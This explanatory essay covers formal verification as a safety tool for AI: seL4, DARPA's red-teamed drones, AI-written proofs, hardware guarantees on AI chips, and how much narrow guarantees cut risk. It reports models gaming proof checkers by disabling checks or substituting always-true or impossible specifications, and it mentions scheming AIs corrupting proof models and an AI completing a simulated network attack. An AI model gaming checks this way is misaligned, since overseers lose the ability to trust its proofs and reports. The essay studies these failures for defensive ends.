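In 2009 the team still had to trust the compiler, assembly code, boot code, cache management and hardware. In *Comprehensive Formal Verification of an OS Microkernel*, Klein, Andronick and colleagues later removed the compiler from that list by proving that the binary code correctly implements the C code. They also proved that the kernel enforces its rules about which programs may access what.

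*The HACMS program* (Fisher, Launchbury and Richards, 2017) reports that the kernel took two person-years to design and write, and 11 more to prove correct. The team spent another nine building tools for the proof. Verification therefore took 20 person-years, or more than two for every thousand lines of C. Heiser (2009), a member of the team, estimated that repeating the work would take six person-years, compared with four to six for conventional engineering.

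Heiser also reported that testing found 16 bugs and verification found about 460. Of the latter, 160 were in the C code, about 150 in the design and about 150 in the specification, which describes what the kernel is supposed to do. An attempted proof can expose an error in the specification if the specification conflicts with the code or breaks an invariant, but not if the code contains the same mistake.

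### Hackers against a verified helicopter

DARPA began its High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems (HACMS) programme by giving a red team six weeks with several unmodified vehicles, along with their documentation and source code. The team found serious vulnerabilities in every vehicle. They connected to a small quadcopter in mid-flight, crashed its operator's computer and took over the controls.

Researchers then rebuilt the quadcopter's software in about 80,000 lines of high-assurance code. They proved that it was free of memory errors, such as writing past the end of a block of memory, which attackers often exploit. They also proved that the drone ignores any message that is malformed or lacks valid credentials. The red team had another six weeks and full access to the source code, but could not break in remotely.

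The second phase used seL4 and a much harder test. Engineers divided the quadcopter's mission computer into two partitions, one running verified code and the other running camera software on ordinary Linux. They set up Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird, a helicopter large enough for two people, in a similar way. This time DARPA gave the red team administrator rights inside the Linux partition, so they could run any code there. The red team still could not get out of the partition or disrupt the vehicles' operation. When they attacked the quadcopter in flight, they destroyed the camera software, but the drone kept flying normally.

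In the third phase, researchers added a verified geofence, which overrides any command that would take the aircraft outside a permitted area. In a demonstration, malware loaded by a dishonest mechanic and malware preinstalled on a camera both failed to make the helicopter leave that area. The geofence worked much like a gatekeeper, because it limited the aircraft's movements without requiring anyone to verify the software that chose them.

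Six weeks without a successful attack is good evidence that the vehicles resist remote attacks through software. The hackers had broken into every vehicle in the same time before the changes, and the proofs explain why their usual methods stopped working. Without the earlier break-ins and the proofs, the result would mean little, because a red team can fail by missing something. The evidence does not cover other attacks, because DARPA assumed correct hardware and no physical access. Attackers could also still jam the drone's radio.

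One reason the hackers could not disturb the flight was that the verified code did not depend on the camera. If it had used the camera to avoid obstacles, the hackers could have sent it false pictures without leaving their partition. An AI confined in the same way could similarly affect things outside its partition through its output, since the point of running it is to use that output.

Fisher and colleagues advised engineers to verify the code on which security depends and isolate the rest, rather than verify everything. In June 2026, the research organisation RAND considered whether formal methods "could meaningfully secure the infrastructure on which artificial intelligence runs", in the words of Society Speaks' *Verified Machine Learning Infrastructure* (2026).

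Applied to AI, the HACMS approach would mean verifying the small amount of code that guards a model's weights and confining everything else. Speed may not be a serious obstacle, since seL4 took 227 processor cycles to pass a standard message, against 206 for a related unverified kernel. Scale is a bigger problem, because the 2009 proof covered a kernel running on one processor, whereas a data centre has many thousands working at once. Klein and colleagues considered proofs about simultaneous processes much harder.

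### What AI has done to the cost of proofs

An AI that writes proofs can be unreliable and still useful, because the proof checker rejects invalid proofs and the AI can try again. The computer scientist Martin Kleppmann made this argument in *Prediction* (December 2025). He expected AI to make verification cheap enough for ordinary software. He also thought AI would make verification more necessary, since he would rather have an AI prove its code correct than have people review it.

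The success rates that Tegmark quoted in 2025 come from Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues (2025), in *A benchmark for vericoding*. In vericoding, an AI receives a formal specification and has to return a program with a proof that the program meets it. The researchers gave nine models five attempts at most tasks and showed them the checker's error messages after each failure. They counted a task as solved if any of the models solved it, so the headline rates are higher than any single model achieved:

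| Language | Solved by at least one model | Solved by the best single model |
|---|---|---|
| Dafny | 82% | 68% |
| Rust, with the Verus verifier | 44% | 31% |
| Lean | 27% | 18% |

The gap between Dafny and Rust probably arises partly because a Rust program, like the Java version of the absolute-value routine, has to handle numbers too large for the machine. Bursuc and colleagues suspected that the models did worst in Lean because most of their Lean training had been in mathematics. The solutions were typically under 100 lines, and longer ones failed more often.

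At about this stage, Galois, a company that had written much of the HACMS quadcopter's software, tried the coding agent Claude Code on proofs. *Claude Can (Sometimes) Prove It* reported that the agent could complete many complex steps by itself but still needed an expert to act as its project manager.

Newer models did much better on small problems. *Isomorphism Is Not Enough* (Sosso, Arora and Spitters, 2026) tested three AI agents on CLEVER, a set of 161 programming problems in Lean. For each problem, the agent reads a short English description, writes a formal specification and a program, and proves that the program meets the specification. In the original evaluation of CLEVER, which had a ten-minute limit, the best systems completed one of the 161 problems. In 2026, Claude Code with the Opus 4.6 model completed 151 of the 157 solvable problems, or 96%.

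That figure counts a specification as valid if the agent judged it a reasonable reading of the description. Sosso and colleagues inspected Claude's judgements and found them reliable. CLEVER's own, stricter test requires a proof that the agent's specification is equivalent to a human-written reference. No agent passed that test on more than 67 problems, or completed the whole task under it on more than 59, largely because half of the references were wrong.

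Each CLEVER problem involves a single function, but AI has also verified larger programs. According to the blog kirancodes, ten AI agents built a version of the compression library zlib and proved properties of it without human help.

### Proofs for 123 existing libraries

Fisher and colleagues had also advised against verifying existing code, because it is easier to write a program and its proof together. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) described an attempt to verify existing code. Working with a company called Theorem, Anthropic used its model Claude to prove security properties of 123 open-source libraries.

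The libraries came from OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that feeds software huge numbers of automatically generated inputs to try to make it crash. Each test is a small program that passes a block of data to the library. Anthropic turned these tests into specifications: Claude had to prove that the test program would exit normally for every input under 64 megabytes, without a crash, memory error or failed assertion (a check that programmers put in their own code). EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reported that the proofs covered 239 of these test programs. The number of possible inputs to each one has more than 150 million digits, so testing could not cover them all.

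OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026) put Anthropic's proofs at about 180 million lines in total. Trustworthy Systems, the group behind seL4, says its proof was about 200,000 lines, all written by hand. The two projects used different proof languages, so their line counts are not directly comparable, but no team of people could have written Anthropic's proofs.

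Claude also found hundreds of bugs that the random tests had missed and prepared fixes for them. One bug was a buffer overflow in libexpat, a library for reading the XML data format. These fixes may be the project's most immediate benefit, because a correction to the source code helps users on any kind of computer.

The proofs themselves cover only code compiled for RISC-V, a family of processors much less common in laptops and servers than x86. Compiling the same library for x86 produces different instructions, which need their own proof. Eight days later, *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) reported a proof covering a Linux program on x86 from start to finish. The limitation to RISC-V therefore looks temporary.

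A more lasting limitation is that a program can be completely wrong without crashing. An XML library that returned an empty document for every input would satisfy Anthropic's specification. The proofs also don't cover parts of a library that the test programs never use. The seL4 team proved a far stronger property, that their kernel does exactly what it should, so comparing their 20 person-years with Claude's running costs doesn't show how much cheaper verification has become.

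Anthropic proved a stronger property in at least one case. OpenNET reported that Claude verified the Linux kernel's version of zlib against RFC 1950, the standard for the zlib data format.

### How verified systems fail

When verified software fails, the cause usually lies outside what was proved. The best-documented example is CompCert, a compiler that translates C programs into machine instructions. The computer scientist Xavier Leroy proved that its output behaves as the source program specifies. In 2011, the programming-language researcher John Regehr reported that he had found 325 bugs by running randomly generated programs through various C compilers. Some of the bugs were in CompCert.

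Fisher and colleagues explained that CompCert's bugs were in its front end, which Leroy had not verified, and in its model of the hardware. Regehr's team spent about six years of processor time testing the compiler's verified middle section and found none of the bugs they had found in every other compiler they tested. The proof had worked, but only for the code it covered. Developers later fixed and verified the front end.

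Wi-Fi is an example of an incomplete specification. When a device joins a network protected by the WPA2 standard, the device and the network agree on an encryption key through an exchange of messages called a handshake. Researchers proved in 2005 that the handshake keeps the key secret. In 2017, Mathy Vanhoef and Frank Piessens broke WPA2 without learning the key. They made devices install the same key twice, which reset a counter that must never repeat and let them decrypt some traffic. The proof was valid, but its specification did not cover when a device should install the key.

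The tools also have to be trustworthy. A proof checker can be very small, but many projects also rely on a translation of the program into the checker's language. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, warned that an AI doing this translation may leave out an error or make a convenient assumption, and the checker will still accept the proof. In one test, researchers asked Claude to model how a program called Etcd implements Raft, a method for keeping copies of data in agreement. Claude essentially reproduced the model from the original Raft paper, which had little to do with Etcd's code. Across the leading AI models, such descriptions scored nearly 100% for syntax but only about 46% for matching the real program.

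Anthropic and Leip avoided this problem by proving properties of the instructions a processor actually runs, so they also don't have to trust a compiler. But they do need an accurate model of the processor, and the problems with CompCert's hardware model show that such models can be wrong too.

An AI may also cheat. Bursuc and colleagues caught models inserting commands that switch off the checker, and had to stop them from replacing a difficult specification with one that is always true. These tricks are easy to block once known, because a program can search for the forbidden commands and people can lock the specification.

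Side channels are harder to deal with. Suppose a verified routine compares a guessed password with the real one, letter by letter, and stops at the first difference. It meets its specification, which is to accept the right password and reject all others. But it takes slightly longer to reject a guess whose first letter is correct. An attacker who can measure the delay can work out the password one letter at a time, and needs at most 208 guesses to find one of eight lower-case letters. Without the delay, there would be about 209 billion possibilities to try.

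Engineers can add a rule that every guess must take equally long, but proving it requires a model of how long each instruction takes on a real chip. Chips use many shortcuts that make timing hard to model. The Spectre attacks, made public in 2018, exploited some of them to steal data from programs with no bugs. The seL4 specification describes what each request to the kernel does, not how long it takes. A hostile program in one partition might therefore learn something about another partition by timing its own use of a shared cache.

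The label "formally verified" is therefore hard to interpret without more detail. Keles (2026), in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, is very optimistic about the technology and thinks AI has already brought it into the mainstream. But he still isn't very confident in a system when someone says they have verified it, because people use the phrase for so many different things.

### Whether specifications are now the bottleneck

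Tolmach and Klaus argued that as AI makes proofs easier to produce, specifications and models become the bottleneck. They work for Runtime Verification, a company that sells expertise in both, but independent evidence supports their view.

The seL4 figures show why such a shift would matter. By Heiser's count, the team spent about two person-years designing the kernel and 12 verifying it, excluding the tools. If AI had done the proofs without human effort, the total would have fallen from around 14 person-years to a little over two, and better AI provers could not have reduced it further. This estimate probably exaggerates the possible saving, because the verification work included finding and correcting 150 errors in the specification.

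Sosso and colleagues found mistakes in 80 of the 161 reference specifications in the CLEVER benchmark, and its creators accepted every finding. Most were slips in translating an idea into Lean. In 15 cases, the writer had used "and" where the meaning required "if … then". For example, a program can meet the specification "if the list has any entries, the program returns the largest", but no program can meet "the list has entries and the program returns the largest", because some lists are empty.

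When the agents had to prove programs correct against the reference specifications, they noticed only about half of the faulty references. Claude produced valid proofs for 34 specifications that were wrong. Having an agent write its own specification and try to prove it equivalent to the reference was much more effective at revealing these mistakes.

Developers could use the same method on real software. Two people or AI systems would write specifications separately, and whoever ordered the program would resolve every difference between them. In 13 of the CLEVER problems, both versions were reasonable readings of the English description, so only someone who knew what the author wanted could have chosen between them. The method can miss errors because CLEVER's test counts any two specifications that no program can meet as equivalent. It also fails if both writers make the same mistake, which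 seems more likely when both are copies of one AI model.

It's less clear whether people will have to do this work. Over several attempts, Claude wrote valid specifications for 159 of the 161 problems, a far better record than the people who wrote the references had. But the descriptions were short and the functions simple. Tolmach and Klaus cited a study in which an AI agent translated graduate-level mathematics into Lean. The checker accepted 89.5% of the agent's statements as well formed, but only 60.5% meant the same as the original.

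In another case they described, an AI had to formalise the deliberately false claim that if 3ˣ = 5, then 3ˣ⁺² = 51 (the right answer is 45). The AI specified that x was a whole number. No whole number satisfies 3ˣ = 5, and anything follows from an impossible assumption, so the false claim became provable. An AI that earns rewards for finished proofs has a reason to make "mistakes" like this. Ammann's worry that a scheming AI could corrupt the models behind a proof also applies to specifications.

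The effort of writing a specification depends heavily on what people want to prove. Anthropic could verify 239 test programs partly because they all shared one simple requirement, and for zlib it could use a published standard. A compiler's specification is also short, since the output only has to behave like the source program. Fisher and colleagues thought this helped explain why CompCert took three person-years and seL4 took many more. Sometimes the most important property fits in one sentence. Category's *finding bugs that frontier models miss* describes a proof that every transaction a blockchain accepts will be able to pay its fees. The proof took four person-weeks in July 2025, when AI agents were much less capable.

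Most software has no such standard or one-sentence summary. A hospital might want its record system to show each file only to staff who need it, but somebody has to decide what "need" means in an emergency, and the answer will differ between hospitals. A general-purpose AI is an extreme case of this problem. Making proofs easier to produce does little to answer Hatfield-Dodds's objection, because he doubted that anyone could write the specification.

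Specifications have probably become the bottleneck for small functions, though they were never much of an obstacle for properties as simple as not crashing. It is too early to say whether they are the bottleneck for a complete kernel or database, because most of the benchmarks test single functions and Anthropic's proofs for the libraries established much less than seL4's did. Proving a large system fully correct may be difficult even with a perfect specification.

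A good test would be to give AI tools to a team verifying something as complex as seL4 and record how the experts spend their time. Halfway through, the team could switch to a much better prover. If the switch hardly changed the finishing date, proofs would no longer be the bottleneck.

The eight projects that ARIA is funding could provide another test, since the programme plans regular attacks on the software its teams verify. ARIA could publish the cause of every successful attack. If most of these attacks exploited behaviour that a specification had wrongly allowed, that would support Tolmach and Klaus. If the attackers mostly got in through code the teams had specified but had no time to verify, proofs would still be the limiting factor.

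## Hardware, locks and proof that a device is the one described

A proof about software assumes that the hardware works as documented. Chip makers prove part of that assumption, but an attacker who can touch the machine, or who helped make it, can make the rest false. Advocates have proposed devices that detect tampering and sign statements about what they have done. Such devices could matter most in agreements between governments that don't trust each other.

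### What chip makers prove

A manufacturer cannot easily fix a circuit after selling it, so chip makers have had more reason than software companies to use formal verification. According to a commenter under *Provably Safe AI*, Intel gave multi-million-dollar grants to academics in the field in the 1990s, after a division error in its Pentium chips.

These proofs treat a chip as digital logic, a network of gates that turn 0s and 1s into other 0s and 1s. A circuit that divides one 64-bit number by another can receive about 3.4 × 10³⁸ different pairs of inputs, so a tool has to reason about large groups of them at once. In 2023, engineers reported that proving one such circuit correct took seven and a half hours of computing. A whole processor is far more complicated, so designers typically prove the parts most likely to contain hidden errors and test the rest on random inputs.

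The digital model leaves out the voltages and electric charges that represent the 0s and 1s. Omohundro's example of the danger in this omission was Rowhammer, an attack on DRAM, the standard kind of computer memory. DRAM stores each bit as a charge in a capacitor and arranges the capacitors in rows. The charges leak, so the memory refreshes every row many times a second. Reading a row slightly disturbs the charges in the rows beside it. A program that reads the same rows often enough between refreshes can drain a neighbouring capacitor and flip its bit.

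Suppose an attacker's program can read only rows 7 and 9 of memory, and a bit in row 8 records whether the program has administrator rights. In the digital model, reading never changes memory, so engineers can prove that the program will never gain those rights. On a vulnerable chip, the attacker can flip that bit by reading rows 7 and 9 over and over. The proof is valid for the model, but the physical memory does something that the model rules out.

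Omohundro wrote that memory becomes more vulnerable as it gets denser and attackers had found ways around the existing fixes. He thought a full solution would probably need a formal model of the memory's materials and electromagnetism. Engineers could use that model to identify every dangerous pattern of reads, then translate programs into versions that provably never produce one.

A sound overapproximation might need much less physics. Engineers could assume that any row read more than N times between refreshes corrupts its neighbours, and prove that the memory controller never allows N reads. They would only have to measure N, but the guarantee would fail if a later batch of chips were more fragile.

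Someone can also add a physical flaw on purpose. Tegmark and Omohundro cited an attack in which a capacitor hidden in a chip charges when a program uses a rare instruction, and eventually opens a backdoor. Proving the original logic design correct would not reveal a capacitor added later.

### Devices that erase their own keys

Tegmark and Omohundro's "provable contracts" depend on hardware that an attacker cannot take over undetected. Each device would hold a secret cryptographic key and use it to sign messages. Only a holder of the secret key can produce these signatures, which anyone with the matching public key can check.

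The device would also contain sensors for things like temperature, pressure, acceleration, radiation, and electric and magnetic fields. If they detected an intrusion, the device would warn the others on its network and erase its key (zeroisation), so the attacker could no longer pass it off as genuine. Tegmark and Omohundro suggested that some devices should also destroy dangerous chemicals or biological materials, or disable themselves by blowing fuses.

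They acknowledged that this would give saboteurs a new way to attack. Someone who wants to shut down a water plant, rather than control it, might only need to shake the right box. Less sensitive sensors would reduce that risk but make a careful intrusion easier.

For full security, they wanted a proof that the sensors detect every physically possible attack. They listed this as an open problem. It is much harder than proving a division circuit correct, because engineers know every input the circuit can receive, but nobody has a complete list of ways to drill, freeze, scan or irradiate a box.

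### How a guarantee on an AI chip would work

The most detailed plan for such hardware is the flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or flexHEG, which Dalrymple conceived. Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, including Ammann and Dalrymple, describe it in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025), a report that ARIA commissioned. Each AI chip would share a tamper-proof enclosure with a second chip, the guarantee processor, which would monitor the data and instructions going in and out.

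Petrie and Aarne (2025), in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, worked through the case of a limit on the computing used to train a model. Developers train large models on thousands of chips at once, so the guarantee processors have to combine their counts:

| Step | Who or what does it | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Measure | Guarantee processor | Counts the arithmetic operations its AI chip performs |
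| Attach | Guarantee processor | Adds a list to all outgoing data, giving the count for every chip that may have contributed to it |
| Merge | Receiving guarantee processor | Adds new chips to its own list and keeps the higher count for any chip already there |
| Sign | Guarantee processor | Signs a certificate for the finished model, which can say only that the total is below the limit |
| Check | Regulator or foreign government | Uses the device's public key to check the signature |

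Separate counts prevent double counting. Suppose chip A performs 2,000 operations and sends the result to chip B, which performs 1,000 more and sends its result back. If the chips kept only running totals, B's total would be 3,000, including A's operations, and A would add that to its own 2,000 and report 5,000. With a separate count for each chip, A records 2,000 for itself and 1,000 for B, which gives the correct total of 3,000.

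A developer could still cheat by disguising the results of an earlier training run as new data. The guarantee processor therefore records a hash, or digital fingerprint, of any outside data. An auditor must then confirm either that the data is genuine or that the same fingerprint existed some months earlier. With a limit of 10²⁶ operations per run and a three-month delay, a developer who chained ten runs to reach 10²⁷ would need more than two years.

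The guarantee processor also has to check that the AI chip is running the calculations the developer declared. It's too small to repeat them all, so Petrie and Aarne would have it repeat a random sample. If 1% of the declared results are false, the chance that 1,000 random checks miss all of them is about one in 23,000. If only one result in a million is false, the same number of checks will almost certainly miss it. Sampling therefore provides statistical evidence rather than a proof, and it is much better at catching a large hidden training run than a single altered step.

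Rounding makes the comparison harder. In standard double-precision arithmetic, adding 1 to 10¹⁶ and then subtracting 10¹⁶ gives 0, but doing the subtraction first gives 1. AI chips often add numbers in an unpredictable order, so the guarantee processor may get a slightly different result when it repeats a computation, even if nobody has tampered with it. The checker has to tolerate small differences, and an attacker may try to hide tampering within that tolerance.

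A proof could set strict limits on the effect of rounding, but, as Omohundro accepted, such calculations are unlikely to be practical for large models. A commenter on *Provably Safe AI* thought that an attacker who controlled the order of the additions could dangerously influence a model.

The rules on the guarantee processor can be updated as AI changes. The processor would accept an update only with valid signatures from enough of the parties to an agreement. If seven governments shared control and an update needed five signatures, any three could block it. To stop owners from ignoring updates, the chips could require a new licence every few months.

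Dalrymple originally envisioned a more ambitious device, one with no software bugs that would resist all physical tampering and enforce the agreed rules without reporting anything to anyone. Authorities would not need to know who owned it. Petrie and colleagues, including Dalrymple and Ammann, concluded that important parts of this were probably infeasible, both technically and politically, at least in early versions. A chip cannot observe its user's intentions, many safety properties have no precise definition, and nobody could justify so much trust in hardware without years of experience. They expected early versions to need occasional physical inspections, and therefore a register of where the chips are. This is a clearer concession than most of those that critics have alleged.

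### Whether this is the machine in the proof

Dickson asked how we can know "that the machine described by the proof is this machine". A proof describes an ideal circuit, but the physical machine may have a manufacturing defect or a backdoor. Hatfield-Dodds described a similar gap between an implementation and "base level reality" in *Formal Verification is Overrated*.

Ammann's *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* argues that cryptography can show that a proof belongs to a particular system and that nobody has changed the system since. It suggests flexHEG as one way to do this. When a flexHEG device starts, it can compute and sign a fingerprint of its software. The user then checks the signature and compares the fingerprint with the one in the proof.

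A signature is a good way to verify software, as long as the key remains secret. It does not show that the wires match the design, because it shows only that the signer had the key. Ammann accepted that real confidence also requires hardware that nobody has tampered with.

Several physical attacks published in 2025 show how much depends on this condition. Academic researchers attacked the protected modes that Intel and AMD build into their server processors. In two of the attacks, WireTap and TEE.fail, they used equipment costing less than $1,000 to record the encrypted traffic between a processor and its memory, and recovered secret keys that the processors use to sign statements about themselves. With such a key, an attacker can make an unprotected computer look like a protected one. The manufacturers had not promised protection against attacks of this kind.

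FlexHEG would be harder to attack in this way, because the memory would be inside the enclosure too. A fine mesh of wire in the walls could reveal an intrusion, since cutting it changes its electrical properties. But an AI chip can give off 1,200 watts of heat, so the walls must either conduct heat very well or let air or liquid through. When Petrie and Aarne wrote, four products held the highest American security rating for tamper-responsive enclosures, and nobody had publicly broken them. Petrie and Aarne still thought a nation-state could probably defeat the best enclosures available, but they could not estimate the cost per device.

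An enclosure also does not protect against a backdoor that was present before it was sealed. Petrie and Aarne proposed publishing the guarantee processor's design and comparing it with scans of randomly chosen chips. They also suggested using three guarantee processors from different manufacturers and accepting the majority result when they disagree.

Random inspection works well against widespread cheating. If 1% of chips contain a backdoor, inspectors who examine 300 of them have a 95% chance of finding at least one. If only one chip in 10,000 has a backdoor, their chance falls to about 3%. Missing a few bad chips may not matter much when enforcing a limit on huge training runs, because a cheat would need thousands of them, but a single compromised DNA synthesis machine could be enough to do harm. Ammann's answer to Dickson is therefore stronger for treaties about computing power than for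 the individual dangerous machines that Tegmark and Omohundro also wanted to control.

### Assurance between rivals

Two governments may both fear an AI race but keep racing because neither can tell whether the other has slowed down. Inspectors could find out, but they might also learn military and commercial secrets, and no international body has the trust of every major power. Petrie and colleagues want hardware to replace a trusted third party and to produce the kind of confidential proof about training limits that Ammann had suggested.

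A country would have to account for all its computing capacity to show that it had not secretly trained a model above the agreed limit. Suppose a group of data centres can perform 100 units of computing in a month. If signed records show that permitted jobs used 98 units, a secret training run there can have used at most two.

The same hardware could let a leading country share its AI with a rival by installing the model on sealed chips in the rival's data centre. The rival could use the model privately but could not copy it or remove its safeguards. Petrie and colleagues hoped this would make rivals less afraid of falling behind, and so less likely to take drastic military action.

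They also modelled when an agreement would hold. It was stable if detection was fast enough to keep a cheat's chance of winning the race to 75% or less, and if the players put the risk of catastrophe without coordination at 10% or more and saw winning as at most about 1.5 times as good as keeping the agreement.

In a simplified calculation with these figures, the agreement is worth 1, and losing the race or causing a catastrophe is worth 0. Cheating is then worth 0.75 × 0.9 × 1.5, or about 1.01, so a cheat gains almost nothing. Better verification helps keep that gain small by giving the other side time to respond. If slow detection raised the cheat's chance of winning to 95%, cheating would be worth about 1.28.

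Rivals would first have to trust the hardware. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) considers vetting an existing design, collaborating on a new one, and using redundant designs. If each side supplied its own guarantee processor and both had to approve every certificate, neither side could forge one alone. Either could still block a legitimate certificate by refusing to approve it.

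To stop countries from secretly making chips without guarantee processors, Petrie and colleagues also proposed monitoring chip factories and keeping a register of powerful chips. They noted that rivals who trusted each other enough to accept simpler inspections might not need flexHEG. The hardware is most useful to governments that distrust each other but are still willing to open their chip factories to outsiders, and few governments may fit that description.

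Time is another problem. Petrie and Aarne wanted large-scale deployment by 2027, in time for the data centres that companies planned to build before 2030. They estimated that new chips with built-in guarantees would take roughly four to eight years to displace older hardware at the frontier, counting from when manufacturers began serious work. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) also treated fully on-chip versions as a goal three to five years away. Sealed cabinets, cameras and modified network cards could be ready sooner but would be less secure.

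### The bet on an unpickable lock

A mechanical lock is a much simpler test of whether proofs can cover physical devices. It has no software, and its designers need to consider only a few moving parts. Omohundro and Goldhaber included a "provably unpickable" lock among their 14 proposed projects. Hatfield-Dodds called it "a beautifully compact crux for the overall approach" and offered to bet that nobody would try, or that the attempt would fail in design, in manufacture or against a lockpicker.

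Goldhaber accepted, staking $1,000 against Hatfield-Dodds's $10,000. By the end of 2026, somebody has to produce a lock design with a formal proof that nobody can mechanically pick it, and make at least three matching copies. The design must allow at least 1,000 different keys, and lockpickers must be able to study it beforehand. Hatfield-Dodds wins if no such lock exists by then. Otherwise, experts have until the end of 2027 to pick it, perhaps in an open challenge at the hacker conference Defcon, and Goldhaber wins if credible attempts fail. If nobody makes a credible attempt, each man gives half his stake to charity.

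At these odds, Goldhaber breaks even if his chance of winning is about 9%, so his later estimate of less than 10% meant he no longer saw much advantage in the bet. He did not concede, because he was unsure how far someone might get with better AI alone.

The discussion of the terms showed how hard even this specification is to write. One commenter asked whether a "pick" would include a key-shaped gadget with pressure sensors and electronically adjustable cuts. Another thought finding a good definition was a large part of the challenge, and that an arbiter should judge whatever definition the proof used. The two men agreed to let the team that runs the forum LessWrong settle disputes.

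Omohundro had suggested a promising design principle for locks, which is to separate the parts that sense the key's shape from the parts that check whether it is correct. In an ordinary lock, the same parts do both, so a lockpicker can feel for the right positions one at a time. Separating them is meant to ensure that nothing an attacker can reach reveals information about the correct key.

*The Unpickable Lock* (Vedhathiri, April 2026) describes a lock by the engineer Shane Wighton that uses a similar idea. Turning the key moves the whole internal mechanism behind a solid barrier, where tools cannot reach it. But an ingenious design does not satisfy the bet without a formal proof.

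No lock that meets the terms appears to have been announced by early December 2026, so Hatfield-Dodds will almost certainly win the bet. That would support his complaint that the field was slow to produce demonstrations. It would also suggest that better AI provers are not enough, since they improved enormously during the bet. The lock also requires a formal model of how metal parts bend, wear and fit together, and someone motivated to build that model.

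If nobody seriously tries to build a provably unpickable lock, the lack of one does not show that it is impossible. If Goldhaber had won, he would have had good evidence that a proof about a small mechanical device can still hold once the device is manufactured and experts attack it. Even then, a burglar could have drilled through the lock, and the proof would not have shown whether a sealed AI chip can resist a government laboratory.

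## How much narrow guarantees can lower overall risk

The value of a better lock depends on how many burglars try the door, how many of them the lock stops, and how many of those then get in another way, such as through a window. Advocates and critics of narrow guarantees disagree about much the same three quantities, usually without naming them.

### Alternative routes and necessary steps

Suppose attackers can cause some harm by several alternative routes, and a guarantee protects one domain. Call c the share of the total risk that passes through that domain, q the fraction of this share that the guarantee blocks, and s the fraction of blocked attempts that succeed by another route. The guarantee then removes this share of the total risk:

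c · q · (1 − s)

As an invented example, suppose that without verification, AI-assisted attackers would cause 100 equally bad disasters. In 30 of them, the attackers would break into software that engineers could have verified, so c is 0.3. Verification defeats 24 of those 30 attacks, so q is 0.8. Half of the defeated attackers cause a disaster by another route, so s is 0.5. Verification therefore prevents only 12 disasters, and the total risk falls by 12%. If the disasters differ in size, the values of c, q and s should be shares of the expected harm rather than of the number of attacks.

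Better proofs would not help much here, because raising q to 1 would increase the reduction only from 12% to 15%. Closing the other routes, so that s fell to 0, would double it to 24%. Ammann wrote in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* that verified software could plausibly let defenders "exit the cyber cat-and-mouse game entirely". That claim is about q and could be true even if s stayed high.

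The value of s also changes as defenders close other routes. If a building has two doors that are equally easy to get through, securing one removes no risk, because everybody it stops uses the other. Securing the second door then removes all the risk. A funder who judged each door separately would reject the first project and never reach the second. This supports Ammann's view that narrow applications can achieve more together than the sum of what they achieve separately, but it also means that a funder who could afford to secure only one door would not reduce the risk at all.

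The calculation is different when a harm needs several steps in sequence. Suppose an attacker has to enter a network, find the control system and disable it, and the chances of success at these steps are 50%, 40% and 50%. The chance of completing all three is 10%. If a guarantee blocks 80% of the attempts to find the control system, the chance at that step falls from 40% to 8%, and the overall chance falls to 2%. Blocking 80% of the attempts at any one necessary step removes 80% of the harm, which is the formula's result when c is 1 and s is 0.

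The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that evaluates advanced models, tests them on one such sequence, a simulated 32-step attack on a small company network. In April 2026, AISI reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had become the first model to complete all 32 steps, in three of its ten attempts. If a guarantee had blocked 80% of attempts at one unavoidable step, the model's success rate would have fallen from 30% to 6%.

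A step is necessary only if nothing can replace it. An intruder may need administrator rights, but there are several ways to get them, such as exploiting a software bug or stealing a password. A proof that the software has no such bugs therefore blocks only one route, even though every intruder has to get those rights somehow.

Persistent attackers complicate the estimate of q. Suppose a new defence cuts the chance that an attempt succeeds from 50% to 10%. It removes 80% of the risk from an attacker who tries once. But an attacker who can make 20 independent attempts was almost certain to succeed before and still has an 88% chance, so the defence removes only about 12% of that risk. AI makes repeated attempts easy, which weakens any defence that sometimes fails.

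Proofs protect against repeated attacks much better than filters or alert employees do. If no input can crash a program, the millionth attempt to crash it will fail just like the first. An attacker who finds a false assumption behind the proof can exploit it repeatedly, but persistence alone does not weaken the defence. This is probably the best reason to prefer a proof when the attacker is an AI.

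### Attacks on infrastructure

Software flaws are one of many routes for people who use AI to attack a power or water company. ARIA estimates that purely software-based attacks account for 30–40% of the cost of all cyberattacks, which is a reasonable starting point for c. But the estimate covers crime of every kind, and a hostile state planning a blackout may rely more on unknown software flaws than an ordinary criminal does.

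Recent attacks have mostly been unsophisticated. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) has seen a "marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September 2026, but none exploited a new kind of weakness, according to Martin (2026) in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*. Over the summer, models from four leading companies reached real systems during security tests, and most got in by basic means, including exposed login details, according to Martin (2026) in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*. A verified server that accepts a stolen password is still working as specified. But some of the old weaknesses are software bugs that proofs could have ruled out, so this evidence does not put c close to zero.

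Engineers can raise c by moving the guarantee closer to where the damage would happen. Anyone who wants to flood a town remotely by opening a valve must send the valve a command, so a verified limiter beside the valve, like the geofence on DARPA's helicopter, could refuse dangerous commands however the intruder had entered the network. Someone still has to specify which commands are dangerous. That is feasible for a valve, but the operators of the Spanish grid could not do it for their system in 2025.

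Attackers can also shut down infrastructure without touching its controls. In 2021, criminals used a stolen password to enter the business network of Colonial Pipeline, which supplies much of the fuel on the American east coast. Investigators found no sign that they had reached the controls, but the company shut the pipeline down for several days as a precaution. A limiter on the pumps would not have prevented the shutdown.

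### Theft of model weights

Anyone stealing a model's weights over a network has to send them out of the developer's computers, so a verified device that limits the rate of all outgoing data can slow the theft. The device's specification can be very simple, because it only has to count bytes and does not need to recognise weights that a thief has disguised. If the weights fill one terabyte and the device lets out at most 100 kilobytes per second, copying them would take about 116 days, whatever software the thief had broken into.

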